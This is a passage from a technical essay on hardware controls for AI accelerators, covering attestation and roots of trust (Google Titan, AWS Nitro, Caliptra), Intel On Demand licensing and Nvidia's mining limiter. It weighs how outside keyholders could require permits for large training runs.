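2. The boot code checks the signature on Titan's firmware, mixes the firmware's identity into the keys that Titan derives, and loads the firmware.
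3. Titan's firmware checks the signature on the processor's firmware. The processor cannot read its flash memory until this check succeeds.
4. Titan releases the processor, which starts.
5. The processor can measure the software it loads next and send those measurements to Titan.

Google keeps the key that signs Titan's firmware in an offline hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores and uses keys. Several people must approve use of the key. Each firmware release has a security version number. Titan can prove this number to Google's network, so Google can identify machines that still run a release with a known flaw.

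Titan also controls whether a machine can work with the rest of Google's network. Each machine needs a credential, made up of a private key and a certificate. Google Cloud encrypts the credential with a key controlled by Titan and attaches a policy to it. The operating system gets the credential only if the measurements from start-up match that policy. Google Cloud calls this implicit attestation, because a machine that can use its credential must have started as the policy requires.

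This is the closest any of the five makers comes to the refusal that the keyholders need. The accelerator in a rejected machine might still do arithmetic, but a large training run needs thousands of machines that accept each other's credentials. However, Google writes the policy, which covers the software that started the machine and not whether anyone approved the training run.

### Security on the TPU itself

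Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, moves part of this protection onto the accelerator. *Ironwood*, a conference presentation by Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025), lists an integrated root of trust, secure boot, and hardware protection for testing and debugging. The chip also supports two standards that let a server authenticate an attached device and check its measurements.

An integrated root of trust is harder to attack than a separate one because attackers can tamper with the relatively slow connection to an external root of trust, according to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*. The same document says Google uses Caliptra, an open-source root of trust built into the chip, to protect firmware on processors, GPUs and TPUs. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy do not say whether Ironwood's root of trust is Caliptra.

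Their slide on confidential computing lists no encryption of the TPU's memory or of the links that connect up to 9,216 Ironwood chips. Google may have added such encryption in a newer chip, TPU 8tx. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* advertises the chip for "secure and confidential inference" by governments and regulated companies, but marks it as coming soon and gives no security details. The accelerator machine that Google Cloud added to its confidential computing range in June 2026 uses an Nvidia GPU.

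### Who checks a TPU server's report

Google already uses TPUs in a confidential service of its own, Private AI Compute, which handles requests that are too demanding to process on a phone, such as summarizing private messages. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the servers that receive and route requests run in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. The AI models run on a "hardened TPU platform", available from the sixth-generation TPU onwards, with protection that Google calls comparable to a typical TEE. Nobody can log in to these machines and run commands, and traffic between them is encrypted. Google also mentions memory encryption but does not specify whether it covers the TPU's own memory.

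Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the service, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on it in 2025. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, describe how a request reaches a TPU:

1. The phone encrypts the request so that only a server with access to a particular private key can read it. The matching public key is built into the phone's software, and Google's internal key store holds the private key.
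2. The first server obtains an attestation report from its AMD processor and sends it to Borg Prime, the system that assigns work to machines across Google's network.
3. Borg Prime checks the report and issues a signed token with a time limit.
4. The server shows this token to the key store, which then uses the private key on the server's behalf.
5. Each later server creates its own key pair at start-up and gets a token for it from Borg Prime. The servers check each other's tokens before they pass the request on to a TPU.

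For the TPU machines, attestation starts from factory keys bound to Titan. Google compares the results with its own internal reference values, so the full report goes to a Google system. Other servers receive only Borg Prime's assessment of the report. The phone receives indirect evidence that the server passed the check, since a server that had failed could not use the private key.

People outside Google get less information about the service. Google publishes the hashes of the service's programs in a ledger before they handle any requests, and it gave NCC Group access to documents and source code. In the November 2025 release, an auditor could look up which programs Google said it was running but could not verify a particular TPU's report. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence from the phone and the server.

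Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design protects users well against a malicious employee. User data would be exposed only if Google "as a whole organization" decided to expose it, for example by making Borg Prime issue false tokens to an altered server. They considered this unavoidable, because whoever designs a chip can build a hidden leak into it. In theory, several independent providers could split each request so that none of them saw the data, but AI inference needs millions to billions of times more computation than the tasks these methods can handle today.

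The review is limited even as a check on privacy, because it excluded the AMD-based platform and the consultants sometimes had to rely on Google's explanations of its internal systems. They could judge whether the rules on administrators' access looked reasonable, but not whether Google had implemented them as described.

### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and AMD

Amazon's protection centres on Nitro, dedicated hardware and software for running virtual machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, says its employees cannot access a customer's instance (a rented server) or the data the customer sends to an accelerator. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company as including Trainium in this promise. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs makes both Trainium and the Nitro hardware, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, and the control firmware on Nitro's cards accepts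 only signed updates.

In September 2025, AWS (2025) introduced attestation for its instances, including those with AI chips. A customer prepares an approved software image, starts an instance from it and requests a signed report while the instance is running. AWS's key service can release a key only to an instance with the expected measurements. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* explains how a key service outside Amazon can check the report. The regulator, the auditor and the international body could therefore run their own key services for a job on AWS, which Google's service does not allow.

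The Nitro hypervisor signs this report, so the outsiders still have to trust Amazon. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, two of the report's registers usually record the initial boot code, which AWS controls. AWS keeps their values constant so that it can update the code safely, so an auditor could not tell from those registers whether the code had changed. AWS commissioned an outside review of Nitro in 2023, and AWS (2026) describes a new component with a mathematical proof that it keeps virtual machines separate. This separation protects tenants from each other but does not restrain Amazon.

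Amazon has published far less about the Trainium chip. It is unclear from Amazon's descriptions of Nitro whether Trainium has its own identity key and whether it encrypts its own memory. The memory encryption that AWS describes applies to the host processors.

Microsoft also mainly describes the security of the server. Microsoft (2025) lists a management module with a root of trust, Caliptra, confidential computing and a built-in HSM among the security parts of its Azure cloud. Microsoft says the HSM goes into every new Azure server and is designed for the third of the four levels in the US government's standard for such devices. NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* reports that each server with Microsoft's Maia 200 accelerator has four of these chips and one Microsoft-designed processor. It is unclear whether a Maia chip can attest its own state. A Microsoft presentation that covers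 both Maia 100 and confidential computing describes confidential GPU machines that use Nvidia's H100.

Meta has published the least about security, though it has described the workloads and design of its MTIA chips. It develops the chips with Broadcom and has deployed hundreds of thousands of them, according to Converge Digest. StorageReview reports that Meta wrote the firmware in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. This may make the firmware harder to attack, but it does not let anyone outside Meta check which firmware a chip runs. Meta built the early chips to rank and recommend content on its own platforms, so it has had little commercial reason to offer attestation to customers.

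AMD advertises security features for its Instinct MI350 GPUs that resemble Nvidia's. AMD (2025) lists secure boot, protected firmware updates, and identity and attestation based on DICE, an industry standard for deriving a chip's keys much as the H100 derives its attestation key. For the MI350P, AMD also promises encrypted communication between GPUs and recommends pairing the MI350P with its EPYC 9005 processors for confidential computing. These are Zen 5 processors, the generation whose protection TEE.fail broke. AMD does not explain in its brochures who runs the verification service or what the attestation report contains.

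In the table, "unclear" means that the maker's public descriptions leave the point open. The chip may still have the feature.

| Maker and chip | Boot protection | Device identity | Attestation to outsiders | Encryption of memory and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU (Trillium, Ironwood) | Titan on the server, root of trust on Ironwood | Key generated inside Titan | Planned | Traffic between servers encrypted, TPU memory unclear |
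| Amazon Trainium | Signed firmware on Nitro cards, Trainium unclear | Unclear for the chip | Yes, for the instance | Host memory encrypted, Trainium unclear |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Root of trust on the server, Maia unclear | Unclear for the chip | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta MTIA | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| AMD Instinct MI350 | Secure boot and protected updates | DICE identity | Advertised, verification service unclear | GPU communication encrypted, memory unclear |

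### When the designer is also the owner

If the company in the example had designed its 20,000 accelerators itself, it would sign the firmware, register the identity keys, choose the approved measurements and run the verifier. It could then deceive the auditor by changing its own records, without attacking any hardware. If it had bought the accelerators from Nvidia, the reports sent to the auditor would depend on Nvidia's keys, and the company would need a stolen signing key or an attack such as TEE.fail to falsify the evidence.

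Nvidia isn't neutral either, since it profits from every sale. But if it falsely attested a customer's chips, it would be lying for another company and could lose business with its other customers. AMD is in a similar position when it sells Instinct GPUs. A company that attests chips it makes for its own use has no outside buyers whose trust it could lose.

Other customers also benefit when responsibilities are split between firms. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an arrangement in which Apple provides the service, Google the building and Nvidia the accelerators, so no single company controls all the evidence. In Private AI Compute, Google controls all of it. Google's announcement, *Private AI Compute*, presents its "one integrated Google tech stack" as an advantage, which is reasonable for users who already trust Google with their email.

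The Titanium document describes internal controls at Google that require several people to approve administrative actions, so that one employee or one stolen account cannot cause serious harm alone. But the approvers all answer to Google. If its management wanted an unapproved training run, the regulator and the auditor could not stop it by withholding a key, because they would not hold one.

### Why a change could be easier

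The same concentration would make a permission rule easier to introduce. Nvidia's customers could refuse an update that contained the rule, but Google could install it across its own TPU servers through its normal updates. A government would only need to give orders to one company, and inspectors would already know which data centres to visit.

Google also has many of the necessary parts. Borg Prime gives servers tokens that expire, so Google could program it to issue tokens for a large training run only after two of three outside keyholders sign a permit. Titan could withhold credentials from any machine not running this version of the software. Neither change would obviously require a new chip, and Google could try both on a small cluster first.

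Google could remove the rule as easily as it added it. To prevent this, the keyholders would need control over something that Google could not change alone. They could hold shares of the key that signs Titan's firmware, which Google already protects by requiring several approvals. They could also keep their own copy of the registry of Titan public keys and witness the registration of each Scribe. An outside verifier could then check Titan's signatures directly instead of relying on Borg Prime.

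These changes would make it harder to cheat undetected, but Google would still have the chips in its buildings and could design a new generation without the rule. It also rents out Nvidia GPUs, so a rule that covered only TPUs would leave another way to train a model. I expect multi-keyholder authorization would be easiest to test at a company like Google, but hard to enforce there against the company's wishes.

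| Requirement | Google's TPU servers | What outside keyholders would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Met within Google | Their own copy of the registry, and evidence that its keys belong to real chips |
| Proof of state | Partly met, because the reports go to Google's systems | Direct access to the reports and to the software behind the approved hashes |
| Refusal | Partly met, because a machine with unapproved software cannot get its credential | A check on the training run as well as on the software |
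| Several signatories | Not met, because Google runs the approval process itself | Shares of the keys that sign the firmware and the permits |
| Expiry | Partly met, because Borg Prime's tokens expire | Permits with a time limit for each job, and a clock that Google does not control |
| Resistance to the owner | Not met, because the owner signs the firmware and judges the reports | An independent signer, and inspectors in the data centres |

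## Caliptra, the open root of trust

Caliptra is a root of trust that Google, Microsoft, AMD and Nvidia, which compete in accelerators, have designed together since 2022. It is a small security block for data-centre chips such as processors, GPUs and TPUs. Its hardware design and firmware are public, and any chip maker can use it. It gives a chip an identity, measured boot and attestation, and it runs its own firmware only if both the maker and the owner of the chip have signed the image.

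### Who designs it

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that Facebook started in 2011 to share hardware designs, announced version 0.5 of the Caliptra specification in October 2022, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust* (2022). Microsoft lists itself, AMD, Google and Nvidia as Caliptra's founders. CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation group for open chip designs, now hosts the code.

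Anyone can contribute to Caliptra, attend its meetings or build it into a chip. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation for chip designers, a committee of the four founders settles major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. If each founder has one vote, no single company can force a change through or block one. But the vote covers only the published design, so a founder does not need the other three's approval to use different firmware on its own chips.

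| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | March 2024 | First full specification |
| 2.0 | July 2025 | ML-DSA signatures, and a larger "subsystem" that can control the start-up of the whole chip |
| 2.1 | October 2025 | ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on keys, and support for protecting the encryption keys of storage drives |

ML-DSA and ML-KEM are post-quantum methods, meant to stay secure against a large quantum computer, which could forge today's elliptic-curve signatures. Version 1 already supported LMS, an older post-quantum signature built from hashes. An LMS key can make only a fixed number of signatures, $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ with Caliptra's settings, and the signer must never use the same part of the key twice. That many signatures is plenty for firmware releases, but three keyholders sharing a key would have to keep a common count. ML-DSA has no such limit. In version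 2.1, the maker and the owner each sign twice, once with an elliptic-curve key and once with LMS or ML-DSA, so a forger has to break both methods.

### From the fuses to a signed report

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the main specification, and a CHIPS Alliance specification for the read-only boot code describe the start-up in version 2.1:

1. Caliptra is among the first parts of the chip to start. Its read-only code tests the cryptographic circuits.
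2. The hardware reads a scrambled secret from the fuses, unscrambles it and places it in a key vault, which software can use but not read.
3. From this secret the code derives the initial device identity, a key pair that the maker certified in the factory.
4. The code mixes in a random value that the owner can burn into the fuses on delivery. This produces a second key pair, the local device identity. The initial identity signs a certificate for it, and the code erases the initial identity's private key.
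5. Caliptra receives a firmware image and checks its signatures.
6. If the image passes, the code mixes in a measurement of the first firmware stage, the chip's debug setting and the signers' public keys. The result is a third key pair, which the local identity certifies before the code erases that private key too.
7. The first stage repeats the process for the second, which runs from then on and handles attestation requests.

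In simplified form, each layer's secret is

$$c_j = \text{HMAC}(c_{j-1}, m_j)$$

where HMAC is a hash function that also takes a secret key, $c_{j-1}$ is the previous layer's secret and $m_j$ is the new input. As with the H100's attestation key, the calculation is one-way, so an attacker who takes over the last stage of firmware does not learn the chip's permanent identity.

The owner's random value in step 4 protects against a thief who copied the chip's secret before delivery. The chip should mix this value with its own random numbers so that even the owner does not know the result. Nvidia's customers have to trust that no factory copy of the secret survives, and this step would reduce the need for that trust. But the owner has to record the chip's new identity on arrival, in a place where nobody can interfere. In the example of the 20,000 accelerators, the owner is the company, so the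 keyholders would want somebody present when it records the identities.

Other firmware on the chip hands its measurements to Caliptra, which signs them on request together with the verifier's nonce. Caliptra also keeps a cumulative record of updates made without a restart. Suppose firmware version B has a known flaw. One chip goes from version A to B to C, and another goes straight from A to C. Both now run C, but their records differ:

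$$H(H(H(0 \,\|\, A) \,\|\, B) \,\|\, C) \ne H(H(0 \,\|\, A) \,\|\, C)$$

A firmware version cannot erase its own entry in Caliptra's record, so an auditor can find out that it ran. The record starts over when the chip loses power, and it covers firmware, not training jobs.

Caliptra's ability to block unapproved firmware depends on how the chipmaker integrates it. In passive mode, the only mode in version 1, Caliptra checks its own firmware but only measures the chip's other firmware, and the chip's other boot code decides what runs. In subsystem mode, Caliptra also checks a signed list of hashes for the other firmware and sends a hardware signal for each approved piece. The chipmaker still has to wire the chip so that firmware cannot run without this signal.

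### What the two signatures require

The purpose of the two signatures is that the maker vouches for the firmware and the owner controls which updates reach its machines. If $pk_v$ and $pk_o$ are the maker's and owner's public keys, $s_v$ and $s_o$ their signatures, $m$ the signed part of the image, and $f$ the hash of the expected owner's key, Caliptra accepts the image only if

$$V(pk_v, m, s_v) = V(pk_o, m, s_o) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad (f = 0 \ \text{ or } \ H(pk_o) = f)$$

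The maker's key must also match a hash that the factory burned into the fuses.

The last condition matters because the image carries its own copy of the owner's public key. If the chip holds no owner hash ($f = 0$), anyone with an image the maker has signed can generate a new key pair and sign as the owner. The chip therefore always requires an owner's signature, but ties it to a particular owner only if it holds an owner hash. Only the main specification includes this exception. The boot-code specification describes the comparison as if a mismatch always stopped the chip.

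A verifier can tell the two cases apart, because the certificate from step 6 depends on the owner's key and on whether its hash is in the fuses. Keyholders would have to check this for every chip.

"Owner" here means the firmware owner, which IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* defines as the party that installs its verification key and so controls which firmware may run. This party need not be the buyer, so a maker can be the owner of chips it has sold.

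The role can also pass to a new owner. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* describes how a companion controller chooses the owner's key at each full start-up. A small record holds the new owner's key, and the controller authenticates that record before using it.

| State of the chip | Owner's key that applies |
|---|---|
| Maker has not set up ownership transfer | The hash in the fuses, if there is one |
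| Transfer set up, but no owner locked in | The hash in the fuses, if there is one |
| New owner locked in | The new owner's key, which overrides the fuses |
| New owner locked in, but the record is damaged | The controller tries to recover the record, and the chip stops if it fails |

The chip maker supplies the controller's boot code, so the owner's protection depends on code that the other signer wrote.

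### Keyholders in the owner's place

Suppose a maker delivered the 20,000 accelerators with Caliptra in subsystem mode and set the owner key to one shared by the regulator, the auditor and the international body. The firmware image has room for only one owner, so the three would use a threshold signature that any two of them could produce. If a government then ordered the maker to sign firmware that lacks the two-of-three test, the chips would reject it because the keyholders had not signed it. The same order would succeed on an H100, where Nvidia alone signs the firmware.

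This protection has four conditions. The maker must install the keyholders' hash before delivery, because a company that receives a chip with blank fuses could burn in its own. Ownership transfer must be off, or at least require the keyholders' consent, because a newly locked-in key overrides the fuses. The test must be in firmware that the signatures cover, which in passive mode is only Caliptra's own firmware. The keyholders also need a threshold method for both kinds of signature, and the methods for ML-DSA are newer and less tested than those for elliptic curves.

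Even then, they would be approving the software, not each use of it. Two signatures on a firmware image let it run on every chip that accepts those keys, for any job, any number of times. The company could start a hundred training runs without asking again, unless the firmware tested each job.

Firmware approval is also hard to withdraw. The image contains start and end dates, but Caliptra only copies them into the certificates it issues and doesn't check them against a clock at start-up. A remote verifier can reject an expired certificate, but the chip will still start. To block an old release permanently, somebody has to raise the minimum version number in the chip's fuses, and the company has no reason to help. Makers can also turn off the version check.

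Caliptra has something close to a single-action permit for debugging. In subsystem mode, an engineer who wants debug access to a finished chip must request one of up to eight access levels. The chip returns its identifier and a random number. The holder of the debug key for that level signs both, and the chip checks the signatures before granting access. The permission works on only one chip and, because of the random number, only once. A job permit could use the same exchange, with the hash of the job in place of the debug level. But debug access requires only one key, and the exchange happens at start-up, when no job is running.

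### Commitments and chips

The founders' support shows that they intend to use Caliptra, but not which chips contain it. Google says it already uses Caliptra on TPUs, and Microsoft lists it for its Azure cloud, but neither names an accelerator model that contains it.

Nvidia's H100 went on sale in the same year as the first draft specification, and both it and Blackwell start from Nvidia's own security processor. It is unclear whether any Nvidia accelerator on sale includes Caliptra. When the four companies finished the specification, Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* still treated compliant chips as a question for the future.

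CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* (2024) gives February 2025 as the planned date for freezing version 2's verified hardware design. Large chips usually take more than a year to go from a frozen design to volume production, so accelerators already in data centres are more likely to contain version 1, if they contain Caliptra at all. Those accelerators would have only the passive mode, without ML-DSA or control over the rest of the chip's firmware. The dual-signature rule exists in working code, but customers cannot yet assume that it protects the GPUs they can buy.

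### Reviews and a power-analysis attack

The security firm NCC Group (2023) assessed Caliptra for Microsoft in August and September 2023, under the Open Compute Project's security audit programme. The review came before version 1.0, so it could not have covered the ML-DSA circuits or the subsystem. CHIPS Alliance has promised further audits of the companion controller's firmware, with published reports.

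The most specific public criticism of Caliptra came from outside the project, when Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2025) attacked its ML-DSA hardware with correlation power analysis. An attacker using this method records how much power a circuit draws over many operations, guesses part of the secret, and keeps the guess that best predicts the measurements. They targeted the step that reduces large numbers after a multiplication, and described their work as the first side-channel attack on an industry-grade post-quantum implementation.

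The ML-DSA private keys inside a Caliptra chip identify that chip, so an attacker who extracted one could forge the chip's reports. The maker and the owner hold the keys that sign firmware. According to CHIPS Alliance (2025), version 2.1 includes side-channel countermeasures for both ML-DSA and ML-KEM. An update cannot add the new circuit to a chip built with the earlier one.

This attack is within Caliptra's threat model, which is broader than Nvidia's and closer to what the keyholders need against a company with its own technicians. CHIPS Alliance assumes an attacker who has full access to the chip's pins, can disturb its voltage or temperature, and can measure its power use and radiation, but it excludes attacks that remove the lid of the chip's package. CHIPS Alliance also leaves the physical design to each maker, so two chips with identical Caliptra code may differ greatly in how well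 they resist the attacks in the threat model.

### What an open design cannot show

The auditor could learn much more about Caliptra than about the firmware on an H100, which is closed and encrypted. Caliptra's hardware design and firmware are open to anyone, and each firmware image includes the identifier of the source code it came from. CHIPS Alliance aims for repeatable builds, which would let the auditor check the hash in a chip's report against that source. Several makers use the same design, so the auditor could apply what they learned to all of their chips, but a flaw in the design would also affect all of them.

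The auditor still could not confirm that a particular chip follows the design. The public files describe a circuit in code, which the maker's engineers turn into a physical layout. A factory then prints the layout in silicon, and another firm may test and package the chip. CHIPS Alliance places factory integration and testing outside its specification. It asks makers to adopt the code unchanged, and for the subsystem this is a condition of using the trademark. The trademark gives a buyer grounds for a complaint, but it doesn't help the buyer detect an altered chip.

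Attestation does not solve this problem. A valid report proves that the maker certified the key that signed it. A dishonest maker could certify the key of a chip that has a hidden way to bypass the owner's signature, and that chip's reports would look the same as those of a chip without one. Inspectors could open a random sample of chips and compare the circuits with the published design under a microscope. This would destroy the samples and require the maker's layout files as well as the public code.

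Caliptra takes up less than a square millimetre of a large chip, and the rest of an accelerator usually remains proprietary. Caliptra signs the measurements that other parts of the chip supply. CHIPS Alliance lists false measurements from the surrounding chip among the threats but gives no countermeasure. An auditor could therefore inspect every line of Caliptra's source and still receive a correctly signed report with the wrong hash for the GPU's control firmware.

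## Intel On Demand and Nvidia's mining limiter

The accelerators described so far use signatures to control which firmware may run, but once it is running, the owner can use the chip for any job without anyone's permission. Two commercial products went further and kept some of a chip's functions under the maker's control after sale. Intel switched off certain features in its server processors and charged customers for a usage licence, a signed permission that the chip checks before it turns a feature on. Nvidia sold a gaming GPU designed to run slowly when its owner used it to mine cryptocurrency.

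### What Intel locked

Intel first presented Intel On Demand in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon and later renamed it, according to TechSpot. *Intel Software Defined Silicon* (Box, 2022) proposed the Linux driver on Intel's behalf and described the scheme as a way to activate extra features after manufacture.

On Demand reached customers with the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable, a family of general-purpose server processors. These chips contain several small accelerators, each a separate circuit for one routine job. The accelerators do not train AI models. *Using Intel® on Demand* (2024), a customer guide from the server maker Lenovo, lists five upgrades.

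| Upgrade | What it turned on |
|---|---|
| Communications & Storage Suite 2 | Faster encryption and compression, and hardware that shares work among the processor's cores |
| Communications & Storage Suite 4 | The same, plus faster copying of data |
| Analytics Suite 1 | Faster database queries |
| Analytics Suite 4 | The same, plus faster copying of data |
| SGX 512 | SGX, Intel's older TEE, with 512 gigabytes of protected memory |

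The fifth generation added a feature that makes several storage drives work as one. Intel sold access through firms such as HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, either as a one-time licence or as metered use.

A processor with no licence still ran ordinary programs. Intel disabled the features only in some Xeon models, so a buyer who needed them from the start could choose another model, as TechInsights' *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It* explains. Intel also expected to benefit, because it could make fewer versions of the processor and let customers or resellers activate features later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Officially Introduces Pay-As-You-Go Chip Licensing*.

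### Installing a licence

Suppose the company with the 20,000 accelerators wants faster compression on the Xeon processor in one of its servers. Lenovo's guide describes the purchase, and the Linux kernel documentation (2022) what happens on the chip.

1. The company orders the upgrade and receives an authorization code by e-mail.
2. An engineer reads the processor's inventory number, which identifies that one chip. The engineer enters it on Lenovo's website with the code and the server's type and serial number, and the website generates an activation key for that processor.
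3. Software writes an authentication key certificate to the processor's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. The processor will use this certificate to check licences.
4. Software writes the licence to the same memory. Intel calls it a capability activation payload.
5. The processor checks the licence using the certificate. If the licence is valid, the processor updates its own configuration.
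6. The engineer switches the server off and on again, and the feature becomes available.

Lenovo can also install the licence in the factory, so some buyers never had to do any of this.

The licence contains the processor's inventory number, so a licence for one chip is useless on another. In simplified form, the processor accepts a licence $m$ with signature $s$ if

$$V(pk, m, s) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad n_m = n$$

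where $pk$ is the public key from step 3, $n_m$ is the inventory number in the licence and $n$ is the processor's own number. The two-of-three test would replace one signature check with three.

A licence needs only one signature, but it is unclear which company signs it. Intel (2022) describes the key stored on the processor as belonging to the "OEM", the industry's term for a firm that builds servers, such as Lenovo. But the processor also authenticates the certificate in step 3, so it must already contain something to check the certificate against, and Intel probably controls that.

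Intel's processor counts rejected certificates and rejected licences separately. Once either count reaches its limit, Intel's Linux tool stops sending that type until somebody restarts the server. Each limit is a three-bit number, so it cannot exceed seven. Guessing a valid signature is infeasible even with unlimited attempts, so the limits are probably more useful against fault injection, which can take thousands of tries.

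### Reports, meters and a possible clock

After installation, software can read two records from the processor. The state certificate lists the processor's licences, and the meter certificate shows how much the customer has used each metered feature. On processors that support attestation, the hardware can sign hashes of both records, so a supplier can check them remotely.

Keyholders would find Intel On Demand's meter useful because it counts how long a feature has been in use, whereas an H100's attestation report covers firmware and settings but not past jobs. The meter doesn't show what the customer used the feature for.

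The meter also contains a counter that only goes up and measures how long the processor has been powered on, normally in steps of one second. This resembles the clock that keyholders need to make a permit expire. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds. If the counter stood at $c_0$ when a job began, the chip could stop the job once the counter reached

$$c_0 + 2{,}592{,}000$$

The company could not gain time by changing the server's date. It could spread the thirty days over several months by switching the chip off, but it would get no more computing. Intel's public documentation does not show how well the counter would resist an owner who opened the machine.

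Intel did not use the counter in this way. Its licence format has separate types for one-time and metered upgrades, but neither has a field for an end date. TechInsights describes metered access as a subscription, so a customer who stopped paying would presumably have broken a contract, but it is unclear whether the processor would have switched the feature off.

Withdrawing a licence also seems difficult. Lenovo lets customers move features from a defective processor to its replacement, using the old processor's inventory number to generate a new activation key. The instructions have no step for removing the licence from the old chip. This is reasonable if the chip is broken, but a permit scheme would need a way to prevent the owner from using the licence on both chips.

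On Demand's installation method is poorly suited to permits that expire often. Every new licence requires a restart, which would interrupt a training run. The licence memory also allows only a limited number of updates, and the processor reports when it has used 50, 75 and 90% of them. These limits matter little to a customer who buys one or two upgrades in a server's lifetime, but keyholders who renewed permits every month would want the chip to accept them without a restart and store them outside the licence memory.

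### How customers received it

On Demand was unpopular. TechInsights compared it to BMW's decision to charge drivers in some countries for heated seats that were already in the car. According to TechRadar, buyers generally expect to be able to use all of their hardware from the day they buy it.

Intel had tried something similar in 2010 with the Intel Upgrade Service. Buyers of one inexpensive Pentium processor could pay for a code that unlocked more cache (fast memory on the chip) and Hyper-Threading, which lets each core work on two tasks at once. Reviewers and enthusiasts reacted angrily, and Intel soon ended the service.

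Intel also appears to have dropped On Demand. It archived the project's public documentation on GitHub in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* took this as a sign that development had ended. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the newer Xeon 6 and 600-series processors lack the feature. Both articles infer the programme's end from signs like these, and Intel may still honour or even sell licences for the fourth and fifth generations. It is also unclear how many customers ever bought one.

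The press attributed On Demand's failure to its unpopularity, not to a break in its security. Few people had a reason to attack the lock, so On Demand is weak evidence that it was strong. It is better evidence of what buyers will accept. Customers resented paying to unlock optional extras, and they would probably object much more to an accelerator that a regulator could stop altogether. A manufacturer that introduced such a lock alone would risk losing sales to competitors, so manufacturers would probably introduce one only if the law required it of all of them.

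### Nvidia's limiter

In early 2021, people were buying large numbers of gaming GPUs to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Mining then meant computing enormous numbers of hashes for the chance of a reward, which GPUs did well. Nvidia wanted more of its cards to reach gamers, so it announced that the new GeForce RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at half speed, as TechPowerUp (2021) reported on 19 February. Games and other programs would run normally.

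In PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, Nvidia said users could not remove the limiter from the driver because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware.

Nvidia did not explain what each part checked. The firmware's signature probably provided much of the protection. The RTX 3060 belongs to the Ampere generation, whose hardware checks Nvidia's signature on the most trusted code, so an owner could not simply install firmware without the limit. The driver was harder to protect because it runs on the owner's computer. If the chip had accepted any driver, an owner could have used an altered one.

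The limiter lost its effect within a month. On 15 March, the website PC Watch confirmed that an RTX 3060 could mine without the restriction, according to bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021). Nvidia then admitted that a driver for developers had accidentally included internal code that removed the limiter in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

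Nvidia fixed the limiter in new RTX 3060 cards, which shipped from mid-May 2021 and needed a newer driver, according to HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief For Crypto-Fatigued Gamers*. The card maker Gigabyte sold them as "LHR", for Lite Hash Rate, and listed them as a new revision. Developers of mining software gradually recovered the lost speed on later cards. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

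In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released software that turned the limit off, so nobody had to forge a signature. A similar mistake with accelerator firmware would be serious for the keyholders. If Nvidia published a signed version without the two-of-three test, the company with the 20,000 chips could install it and keep a copy, and deleting the download would not undo the mistake. Rollback protection would not help as long as the company never installed a later version.

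Such an accident would be less likely if the keyholders had to sign every firmware release, as Caliptra's second signature would allow. The keyholders would still have to examine each release closely enough to notice that the test was missing, and Nvidia's own staff missed a similar problem even though they had the source code.

### Comparing the two locks

| | Intel On Demand | Nvidia's mining limiter | A two-of-three permit for AI chips |
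|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the lock | Withheld extra features from a working processor | Slowed one use of the GPU's basic function | Would block the chip's main work |
| Who signed | One company, either Intel or the server maker | Nvidia alone | Any two of three independent parties |
| Expiry | No end date in the licence format | No permission to expire, because Nvidia meant the limit to be permanent | After a set time or amount of work |
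| Reason to defeat it | To avoid a fee for an optional feature | To double the card's mining speed | To use the whole cluster |

The two companies also had different technical problems. Intel had to switch off particular circuits, which did not require detecting what the customer was doing. Nvidia had to slow down mining without affecting other programs that used the same circuits, so its software had to detect when a program was mining.

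If a permit rule covered only large training runs, AI chips would have to distinguish those runs from other work, and the company could try to disguise a run as something else. Recognizing training is probably harder than recognizing Ethereum mining, which repeats the same known calculation, because training and answering users' requests both consist largely of matrix multiplication. Chips that needed a permit for all work would not have to recognize training.

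On Demand shows that licence checks in mass-produced silicon are practical. Intel put them in ordinary server processors, several firms sold the licences, and customers could install them with standard management software. Each chip accepted only licences meant for it and could report which ones it had accepted. A commercial product has therefore already included much of the technology that usage licences for AI chips would need.

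Intel On Demand lacked what matters most to the regulator, the auditor and the international body. It required only one signature, and the processor still worked if a customer refused to buy a licence. Intel also had no reason to stop customers from using what they had paid for, whereas the keyholders may have to refuse a company that has met every commercial condition.

### Stronger attackers

On Demand's licence check could be extended to a whole chip, because the circuit that locks a compression accelerator could also lock a GPU's matrix units. However, a licence for general computing would face far stronger attackers than On Demand or Nvidia's mining limiter did.

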